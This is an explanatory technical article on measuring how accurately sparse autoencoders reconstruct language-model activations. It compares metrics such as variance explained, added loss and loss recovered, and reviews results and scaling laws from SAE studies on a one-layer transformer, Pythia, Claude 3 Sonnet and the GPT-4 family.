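# How accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of larger language models

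## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its error is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. SAEs are popular in interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally. But the rewriting is never exact, and whatever an SAE leaves out is also missing from any explanation based on the SAE. Researchers don't yet know whether the missing part shrinks, persists or grows as language models get larger. They have measured it in several ways, which can give very different percentages for the same SAE.

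### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Along the way, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. They compute many weighted sums of the vector's entries, apply a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and combine the results. The units that hold the intermediate results are the layer's neurons.

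Both kinds of layer take their input from a running vector and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but that is still few compared with the number of neurons whose output it carries. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream carries the output of about 100 neurons per dimension.

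Most neurons, and most entries of the stream, do not correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can give each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions, provided that few concepts occur together. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, they interfere with each other slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data.

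If superposition is correct, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very long list. The task is to find that list and then identify which directions make up each activation. Solving the second part exactly is computationally hard. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is a weak method. A stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. A reconstruction can go wrong in several ways. The list may lack a direction, or the SAE may pick the wrong directions from a good list. Part of the activation may also not be a sparse sum of directions at all, in which case no list would remove the error.

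### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the basic SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset from $x$ and forms $n$ weighted sums of what remains, and ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. The $n$ entries of $z$ are the latents, which many papers call features. Each latent has a direction, given by one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds everything up. The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

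Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

This loss adds the squared length of the error to a penalty on the total size of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The loss does not include any measure of what the language model predicts afterwards.

The penalty also makes active latents smaller than they should be, which is called shrinkage. Suppose that a single latent would rebuild $x$ perfectly if it took the value 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training minimises $(1-z)^2 + z$, and the minimum lies at $z = 1/2$, so the SAE finds the right direction but gives the latent half its correct value. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain shrinkage. Its Gated SAE avoids the problem by separating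 the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of its size. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets all others to zero and trains on the squared error alone. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

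The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary, and $n$ is its width. Bricken and colleagues used widths from 512 to 131,072 latents for an MLP layer of 512 neurons, while Gao and colleagues reached 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. The average number of latents active on a token is called L0. In a TopK SAE it equals $k$ by design; in other SAEs it depends on the choice of $\lambda$. Nominal width can overstate a dictionary's usable size, because some latents permanently stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. In tests without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die, which leaves a dictionary with in effect a tenth of its nominal width.

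### Error in the activations

A raw squared error means little, since activations in one model may be a hundred times as large as in another. The usual remedy is to divide by the error of a trivial guess. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write the fraction of variance unexplained as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

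where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over tokens. An SAE that always outputs the mean scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0. Explained variance is 1 minus FVU. Because the measure works with squares, it flatters the eye somewhat: an explained variance of 90% leaves an error vector whose typical length is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or nearly a third, of the activation's distance from the mean.

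Gao and colleagues report a "normalized" squared error that also divides by the error of predicting the mean, but they first subtract from each token's vector the average of its own entries and scale the vector to length 1. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues mention scaling the whole dataset by one factor, which doesn't change the FVU because the factor cancels from the fraction. Scaling token by token doesn't cancel. In raw activations, a vector ten times as long as the others can weigh a hundred times as much in both averages; after rescaling, all vectors have the same length. The choice can matter a lot, since in some models a few massive activations supply almost all of the variance. An FVU of 0.1 on rescaled tokens is therefore not equivalent to one of 0.1 on raw activations.

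### Error in the model's predictions

A small error in the activations may affect the language model's predictions more than a large one, depending on what information the error distorts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, points out that explained variance doesn't measure these downstream effects. To see them, researchers run the subject model (the language model under study) up to the chosen layer, replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and look at the predictions.

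The plainest summary is the added loss,

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}} .$$

$L_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary next-token loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the same loss when the model runs on reconstructions. Both are measured in nats. An added loss of 0.2 nats means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. Delisle and Tan call the added loss, $L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}$, the splice cost, and Gao and colleagues call it delta cross-entropy. Both use the difference without normalizing it.

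Added loss and squared error tend to rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking the two across SAEs with the same L0 and different widths. The relation did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training, and at equal squared error their TopK SAEs added less loss than other designs did.

Many papers prefer a percentage. Loss recovered compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by deleting the activation outright:

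$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero ("zero ablation"). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, use an algebraically equivalent formula, and so does *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026). It is still a common yardstick, then, and it depends heavily on the denominator.

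The loss recovered depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 on ordinary text, 2.20 when it runs on an SAE's reconstructions, and 12.00 when the activation is set to zero. The reconstructions add 0.20 to the loss, so the loss recovered is $1 - 0.20/10.00 = 98\%$. If the baseline instead replaces the activation with its average (mean ablation) and gives a loss of 4.00, the loss recovered for the same reconstructions is $1 - 0.20/2.00 = 90\%$.

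Real baselines vary more than that, even within one model. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues list results for SAEs on Gemma-7B, an open Google model with a loss of 2.54 on their test text. The table gives three of these results. The added loss is the SAE's loss minus the model's original loss before rounding.

| Site in Gemma-7B | L0 | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Added loss | Loss recovered |
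|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 14.3 | 3.44 | 30.36 | 0.90 | 96.8% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 11.3 | 2.56 | 2.59 | 0.02 | 51.0% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 0.0 | 2.43 | 3.08 | −0.11 | 121.0% |

Judged by loss recovered, the residual-stream SAE looks nearly perfect and the MLP SAE mediocre, yet the residual-stream SAE adds about forty times as much loss. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far and gives a loss of 30 nats, while guessing uniformly among a quarter of a million tokens would give only about 12.4. Almost any reconstruction scores well against such a high baseline. Zeroing a single MLP output raises the loss only slightly, because the rest of the residual stream still reaches later layers, so the SAE has little loss to recover.

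The last row is even stranger, because that SAE "recovers" 121% with practically no active latents, which leaves little besides its constant offset. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the text they used and the text Google had trained Gemma on. At this site, replacing the activation with its mean lowered the loss. Some researchers also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap. It cannot be negative, so it would show this kind of effect as a change in the predictions, not as an improvement.

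Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline for the reason the first row illustrates. They propose measuring how much training compute it would take to get a model as good as the one running on reconstructions. If $L(C)$ is the loss that a family of models reaches with training compute $C$, and $C'$ is the smaller budget at which $L(C') = L_{\text{SAE}}$, then the compute equivalent is $C'/C$.

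To continue the invented example, suppose that loss falls with compute as $C^{-0.05}$. A rise from 2.00 to 2.20 is a factor of 1.1, so $C'/C = 1.1^{-20} \approx 0.15$. Although the SAE recovers 98% of the loss, the model using its reconstructions has the same loss as a model trained with about 15% of the compute. The GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues shows a similar contrast, recovering 98.2% against zero ablation with a compute equivalent of 10%. A practical drawback of the measure is that it requires knowing the curve $L(C)$ for the model family. The same added loss also gives a lower compute equivalent in a better model. If a larger member of the invented family has a loss of 1.80 and its SAE again adds 0.20, the compute equivalent drops from 15% to about 12%.

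### Sparsity, width and what to hold fixed

All of these numbers depend on how many latents the SAE may use. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues note that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making the description sparser typically makes it less faithful. Allowing more active latents reduces the error, and reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions $d$. Widening the dictionary also reduces the error, because with more directions to choose from, the best few tend to lie closer to the activation.

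In the extreme case, low error is worthless as a goal in itself. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent per token, by holding a latent for every direction an activation might take. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both raise this case. Such a dictionary is a lookup table and would explain nothing about how the model represents anything. Gao and colleagues add that even at ordinary widths, comparing squared errors across dictionaries of different sizes isn't quite fair, because the larger one passes the activation through a looser bottleneck.

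So a reconstruction score is hard to interpret without the SAE's L0 and width. Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing their scores across that whole range. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ask that comparisons match average sparsity, training data and the way the reconstruction is put back into the model.

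Matching SAEs across subject models of different sizes is difficult because the activation vector gets longer as the model grows. Delisle and Tan give every SAE four latents per dimension of the residual stream and 64 active latents, so the dictionary widens with the model while the number of active latents stays fixed. In a stream of 640 dimensions, that would be one active latent for every 10 dimensions; in a stream of 10,240, it would be one for every 160. Whether the second SAE has a stricter limit depends on whether a larger model uses more concepts on a given token or only has more to draw on, which can't be known in advance. Holding L0 fixed and holding its ratio to $d$ fixed are both reasonable conventions, but they are different experiments and could give different trends. The same is true for width, and for the amount of text or compute used to train the SAE.

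### What shrinking, persistent or growing error would look like

Suppose someone trains one kind of SAE on a family of models of increasing size, keeping L0 fixed and width at a fixed multiple of $d$. If reconstruction error shrinks as models grow, FVU falls with model size. Added loss should fall too, and larger models should need fewer latents per dimension to reach a given accuracy.

A persistent error could show up as a flat line in that plot. It could also show up within a single model, when the curve of error against width levels off. Researchers describe such curves with a formula like

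$$E(n) = a\,n^{-b} + e,$$

in which the first term vanishes as latents are added and the constant $e$ does not. If $e$ is clearly above zero, widening the dictionary will never remove that part of the error, at least with the same L0 and training method. An estimate of $e$ is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone has trained, though, and deserves the usual suspicion.

If the error grows, the line rises, meaning that at the same L0 and relative width, SAEs reconstruct a large model's activations less accurately than a small one's. There is some reason to expect this. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it probably has fewer features to find, and Gao and colleagues supposed that a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 would need a very large number of features. If a wide enough dictionary brings the error back down, the growth may only mean that SAEs for larger models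 need more compute. It would be more serious if $e$ itself rose with the size of the subject model, because no dictionary would then be wide enough to offset the increase.

The conclusion can also depend on the unit used. In the hypothetical model family above, the added loss was 0.20 nats for both models, but the compute equivalent fell from 15% to 12%.

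## Reports on single models, from a one-layer transformer to Claude

The earliest figures for SAE error come from papers that each examined one language model, or a couple of small ones. Three of these papers cover models of very different sizes. Two from 2023 are on a one-layer transformer and the small open model Pythia-70M, and one from 2024 is on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Both SAEs and language models have changed a good deal since then, but the papers can still show how the error in one model changed as the SAE's dictionary got wider, and what kinds of thing a very large dictionary misses.

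### Two small models in 2023

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, hoping that so much training for such a small model would give it cleaner representations. Their SAEs reconstructed the MLP activations, the values of the 512 neurons after the ReLU. To collect training data, they ran the transformer on 40 million passages, took the activations for 250 tokens from each and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. Each SAE was trained on just over 8 billion of these, without repeats.

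"Towards Monosemanticity" focuses on an SAE with 4,096 latents, or eight per MLP neuron. Its reconstructions preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides compared with deleting it. The paper's widest SAE, with 131,072 latents (256 per neuron), preserved 94.5%.

The two SAEs belong to a series in which Bricken and colleagues widened the dictionary and kept the weight of the sparsity penalty fixed. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide cut the unrecovered share from 21% to 5.5%, a factor of 3.8. If that share falls as a power of the width, each doubling removes a little under a quarter of what is left. But a curve that levels off would fit the two points just as well, so they give no estimate of an irreducible error. With a fixed penalty, L0 can also change as the dictionary widens, which may account for some of the gain.

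Bricken and colleagues warned against taking the percentages at face value. They expected a long tail of features, in which each further reduction in loss requires more latents than the last. They also thought that deleting the MLP might be an especially bad baseline, because the rest of the transformer had been trained with an MLP in place. A bad baseline would make the percentages too high. In informal experiments, whose data they did not publish, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP. The compute equivalent is based on a similar idea.

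Bricken and colleagues kept finding more latents, and rarer ones, as they widened their dictionaries to 256 latents per neuron. This suggested to them that even 256 was too few to capture every feature of their one-layer transformer. In their main SAE, 168 of the 4,096 latents never activated on 100 million tokens. Another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million and looked like artefacts of training.

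Loss recovered also includes the contribution of latents that nobody can interpret. Bricken and colleagues considered a stricter test, in which a language model would predict each latent's value from a written explanation and the transformer would then run on those predictions. They estimated that a straightforward version with 100,000 latents would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens, so they did not run it.

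At about the same time, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to models with several layers, mainly to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. The SAEs were trained for one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activation vectors from the Pile, far less data than Bricken and colleagues used. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

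To check how much information their SAEs lost, they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction. The model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the added loss is

$$\ln 40 - \ln 25 = \ln 1.6 \approx 0.47 \text{ nats}.$$

Put another way, the geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from 1/25 to 1/40.

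This figure measures something different from the 94.5% of Bricken and colleagues, so the result is not necessarily much worse. If deleting the stream at layer 2 raised the loss from 3.22 nats to 10, a value chosen only for illustration, the loss recovered would be $1 - 0.47/6.78 \approx 93\%$.

Cunningham and colleagues do not give the dictionary's width or L0 alongside the perplexities, though both affect them. When they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice of penalty. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

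The missing part of the activation also affected the results when they used an SAE to edit Pythia-410M. They gave the model sentences in which, for example, Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the natural next word is "Bob". They then changed the latents at layer 11 to the values they had taken on the same sentence with another name in Bob's place, and measured how closely the model's predictions matched those for the second sentence. This edit changes only what the latents encode, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct still comes from the first sentence. SAEs trained with a heavier sparsity penalty reconstructed less accurately, and the closest match they could reach was worse.

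They had less success with MLP layers than with the residual stream. Beyond the early layers, many latents died, sometimes leaving no more live latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues had tried to reduce the same problem by resetting dead latents several times during training, each time pointing them at activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The number of latents an SAE could use therefore depended on the training method and the site in the model, as well as on the model itself.

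### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model, a question earlier work had left open. They used the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using, which was the middle-sized model in Anthropic's range at the time. For commercial and safety reasons they did not disclose the model's size, and they left the units off some of their plots.

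They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. Using it also eases a problem they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. The stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so it combines the parts of a feature that those layers contributed, but it doesn't include parts from later layers. Ideally, they would have used transcoders (relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input) for the MLP layers, but cross-layer superposition makes transcoders especially hard to apply.

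The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. All three averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. The FVU was therefore at most 0.35, so the length of a typical error vector was at most about 0.59 times a typical activation's distance from the mean.

The 65% is a minimum for all three dictionaries, so it doesn't show how much better the widest one did than the narrowest, or how quickly the error falls with width. Templeton and colleagues came a little closer to measuring this in separate experiments, where they varied the width and the number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the SAE's training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. But that loss includes the sparsity penalty, so it can fall without any drop in the squared error. They considered the loss a useful proxy for the quality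 of a dictionary, but had little confidence that it was the best one.

Many latents in the wider dictionaries did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. The table gives the share that were inactive and the approximate number that remained.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Living |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

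Making the dictionary 32 times as wide produced only about 11 times as many living latents. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the share of dead latents. If so, the widest dictionary is a poor test of what 34 million working latents could achieve.

Anthropic's researchers also blamed shrinkage from the sparsity penalty, which they believed significantly harmed their SAEs regardless of how many features the SAEs had learned or how much compute was used to train them. An alternative penalty improved their proxy measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify. So at least some of the unexplained variance probably came from how Anthropic trained SAEs in early 2024, and a better method might have removed it without changing the SAEs' width or Sonnet itself.

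The SAEs might also reconstruct activations from real conversations less accurately, because their training text resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data and included no conversations in the format that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude.

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by holding one latent at an artificial value and watching how the output changed. When they set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. These results do not show that the SAE reconstructs activations accurately, because in every steering experiment they computed the reconstruction error and added it back unchanged, so the later layers still received everything that the SAE had missed. Steering can work well with an SAE that reconstructs badly, as long as the steered latent points in a direction that the model uses.

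Anthropic kept working on dictionary learning after the Sonnet paper. Its *Circuits Updates* (2025) include a note on optimisation techniques for the method, and five of the note's six authors had worked on the Sonnet paper. The 65% floor comes from one method and one model in the spring of 2024, and is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's dictionaries can do now.

### Rare concepts and the cost of a full dictionary

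Explained variance measures how much of the activations a dictionary fails to reconstruct, but not which concepts it lacks. Templeton and colleagues also looked for particular concepts missing from their dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their 34-million-latent dictionary.

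To test for a concept, they started with a short phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five latents that responded most strongly to the last token and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept.

They applied the test to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each word occurs in text like the SAEs' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones did not. A dictionary with $N$ living latents had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency was slightly below $1/N$, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. For the widest dictionary, which had 12 million living latents, the threshold was a little less than one occurrence in 12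 million tokens.

On this pattern, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents. The SAE would need more data as well. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must encounter a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to $N$. The compute for training an SAE is proportional to its width multiplied by the number of training steps, so under this assumption

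$$\text{compute} \propto N \times N = N^2 .$$

A billion living latents is about 83 times as many as 12 million. Reaching a billion would take roughly $83^2$, or 7,000, times as much compute, assuming the same share of latents died.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They had no estimate of the total and weren't sure that a total was the right thing to ask for. They expected that finding all the features at every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself. They considered this untenable and called for significantly more efficient algorithms. Their suggestions included a mixture of experts, which would activate only part of a very large SAE at a time, and methods that learn rare features from less data. Bricken and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty in 2023. They calculated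 that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and they thought that training it might take more compute than training the original model.

The missing boroughs don't necessarily mean a high reconstruction error, though. Templeton and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own. A dictionary with no latent for New York City, for example, might have one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, which together would identify the city. A dictionary could also lack a concept entirely and still have a low FVU if the concept turns up only once in a billion tokens, because something that rare barely affects an average over tokens.

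Taken together, rare concepts may matter more. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their result has to do with Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item occurs about $1/n$ times as often as the most frequent one. Adding up these frequencies over any tenfold range of ranks gives

$$\sum_{n=N}^{10N} \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln 10 ,$$

whatever the value of $N$, provided it is large. So the concepts ranked between 10 million and 100 million would occur about as often, in total, as those ranked between 1 million and 10 million. If the error came mainly from missing concepts, and each occurrence added about the same amount, every tenfold increase in living latents would remove about the same slice of error. On the reasoning above, it would also cost about 100 times as much compute. This is only a rough model, but it shows how an SAE could go on improving without ever getting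 close to zero error at a price anyone would pay.

Some of the new latents in a wider dictionary divide an existing concept more finely, and others represent new concepts. The 1-million-latent dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, which split into two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34-million dictionary. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest one.

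### Why the figures form no trend line

The table puts the headline figures together.

| Report | Subject model | Activations | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 79% of loss recovered with 4,096 latents, 94.5% with 131,072 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Residual stream, layer 2 | Perplexity up from 25 to 40 (0.47 nats added) |
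| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Residual stream, middle layer | At least 65% of variance explained |

The difference between 94.5% and 65% in the last column doesn't show that SAEs become less accurate as models grow. The first number is a share of the loss and the second is a share of the variance, and no general formula converts one into the other. For the same reason, the 98.2% of loss recovered by the GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues may not be a better result than Sonnet's 65%.

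Reporting loss recovered for every model would not make the results comparable, because the baselines differ. Bricken and colleagues used the loss with an MLP layer deleted. For Pythia or Sonnet, the baseline would be the loss with the residual stream deleted, and the Gemma-7B results show how much higher loss recovered can be with that baseline.

The SAEs also differed in sparsity. Each team chose the weight of the sparsity penalty, and training determined L0. Bricken and colleagues used a weight of 0.004 for their widest dictionary, Cunningham and colleagues used 0.00086 for several of theirs, and Templeton and colleagues used 5. These weights don't show how the SAEs compare in L0, because the teams set up the loss differently. Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector, while the other two teams summed it. Templeton and colleagues also rescaled the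 activations first, and they note that their weight of 5 is meaningful only with that rescaling.

The one-layer transformer's SAEs were also trained on at least 160 times as many activation vectors as the Pythia SAEs were. An SAE trained on too little data may reconstruct badly, so part of the Pythia SAEs' error may come from undertraining rather than from Pythia's size.

Finally, Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size, so nobody outside the company can place it on a plot of reconstruction accuracy against model size, or work out how many latents the SAEs had for each dimension of the residual stream. The dictionary of 34 million latents is far larger than the 131,072-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, but theirs may have captured a larger share of what its model had learned.

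The comparisons within each model are more reliable, and both show improvement with scale. Wider dictionaries recovered more loss in the one-layer transformer, and larger training budgets gave a lower training loss in Sonnet. It is less clear how far these trends apply to other models. In a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, the company's researchers expected the details of their scaling trends to vary with the subject model, the layer and the way they optimise the SAE, but thought that many of the qualitative trends would hold more broadly. Bricken and colleagues had already asked in 2023 how the ideal number of latents per neuron, and the data needed to train them, change as the subject model gets bigger. Answering that question requires training SAEs in the same way on several models that differ mainly in size.

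## OpenAI's scaling experiments on the GPT-4 family

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 and on a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup, so the models differed mainly in size. They released the results in June 2024 and published them at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. In the same paper, they present scaling laws for SAEs on GPT-4 itself and a dictionary of 16 million latents that they substituted into the running model.

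### Larger models need wider dictionaries

Gao and colleagues took activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through each model in the series. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it was specialised for predicting the next token. They ran the models on passages of 64 tokens. All their error figures are normalised and computed on activation vectors rescaled to length 1.

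With 32 active latents per token, larger subject models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The exponent of the scaling law was also worse for larger models, meaning that widening the dictionary reduced their error less.

The evidence for this is a single plot of error against the number of latents, both on logarithmic scales, with colour showing the compute used to pretrain each subject model. The colour scale runs from $10^{-6}$ to 1, where 1 presumably stands for GPT-4. The error axis is marked from 0.2 to 0.6, and the latents axis from 10,000 to 100,000.

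A worse exponent is a bigger problem than needing a fixed multiple of the latents, because the gap between models grows as the target error falls. Suppose that error falls as $n^{-0.25}$ in a small model and as $n^{-0.20}$ in a large one, where $n$ is the number of latents and both exponents are invented. Halving the error takes 16 times as many latents in the small model and 32 times as many in the large one. Halving it again takes 256 and 1,024 times the original number. If the large model needed twice as many latents as the small one at the start, it needs eight times as many after the two halvings.

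At a fixed width and $k$, error grows with the size of the subject model. It is less clear whether enough latents would bring a large model's error down to a small model's level. That depends on whether the irreducible error also grows with model size. Gao and colleagues don't report irreducible errors or exponents for the individual subject models.

OpenAI also left out the number of parameters, the number of layers and the dimension of the residual stream for every model in the series. Without the dimensions, nobody outside the company can replot the results against latents per dimension, which might narrow the gap.

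Holding $k$ at 32 may matter even more. According to the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, going from 32 to 128 active latents would lower the error of a dictionary with 131,072 latents from about 0.42 to 0.34. Getting the same reduction with $k$ at 32 would require a dictionary almost 19 times as wide. If larger models use more concepts on each token, allowing more active latents for them might close much of the gap, but the paper doesn't test this.

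The short passages may instead make the gap in reconstruction accuracy between large and small models look smaller. In GPT-2 small, a much older OpenAI model, Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, and they suspected that the residual stream holds more features there. They also worried that 64 tokens might be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Large models probably use long contexts more than small ones do, so longer passages could widen the gap, but this is a guess.

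The plot shows only the error in the activations. Gao and colleagues do not report how much the SAEs increased the loss of the smaller models in the series, so their results don't show whether the damage to predictions grows in the same way.

### Two scaling laws and their floors

For GPT-4 itself there are actual formulas. Gao and colleagues fitted one of them to the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of training compute, whether or not the SAE had finished improving:

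$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

Here $L$ is the normalised error and $C$ is the compute spent on training the SAE, as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. At $C = 0.00001$ the formula gives

$$0.09 + 0.056 \times 2.63 \approx 0.24,$$

and at $C = 1$ it gives $0.09 + 0.056 \approx 0.15$. In other words, an SAE that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 0.15. This is an extrapolation over some five orders of magnitude, as the marks on the plot's compute axis stop at $10^{-5}$. The smallest SAEs did not fit the trend well.

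Because the exponent is only 0.084, halving the part of the error above 0.09 would take $2^{1/0.084}$, or about 3,800, times as much compute. Gao and colleagues call the whole approach "arguably unprincipled" because it compares errors across dictionaries of different widths.

Their other formula is for SAEs trained until the error stopped falling. It covers the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$ together:

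$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The formula looks worse than it is. Once $k$ is fixed, it becomes a power law in the width plus a constant. With $k = 128$, for example, $\ln k$ is 4.85, and collecting the terms gives

$$L(n,128) \approx 2.14\,n^{-0.221} + 0.177.$$

The table gives the formula's results for three values of $k$, calculated from the published coefficients rather than measured. The columns for 16.8 million and one billion latents are also extrapolations, because the plot of the fit has axis marks only at 10,000 and 100,000 latents.

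| Active latents ($k$) | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million | 1 billion | Irreducible term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

With $k = 128$ active latents, the irreducible term accounts for about half of the error at a dictionary size of 131,072 latents and almost nine tenths at a billion, where further widening would reduce the error very little. Increasing $k$ makes the error fall faster as the dictionary widens. It also lowers the irreducible term, but quadrupling $k$ reduces it by only about 11%.

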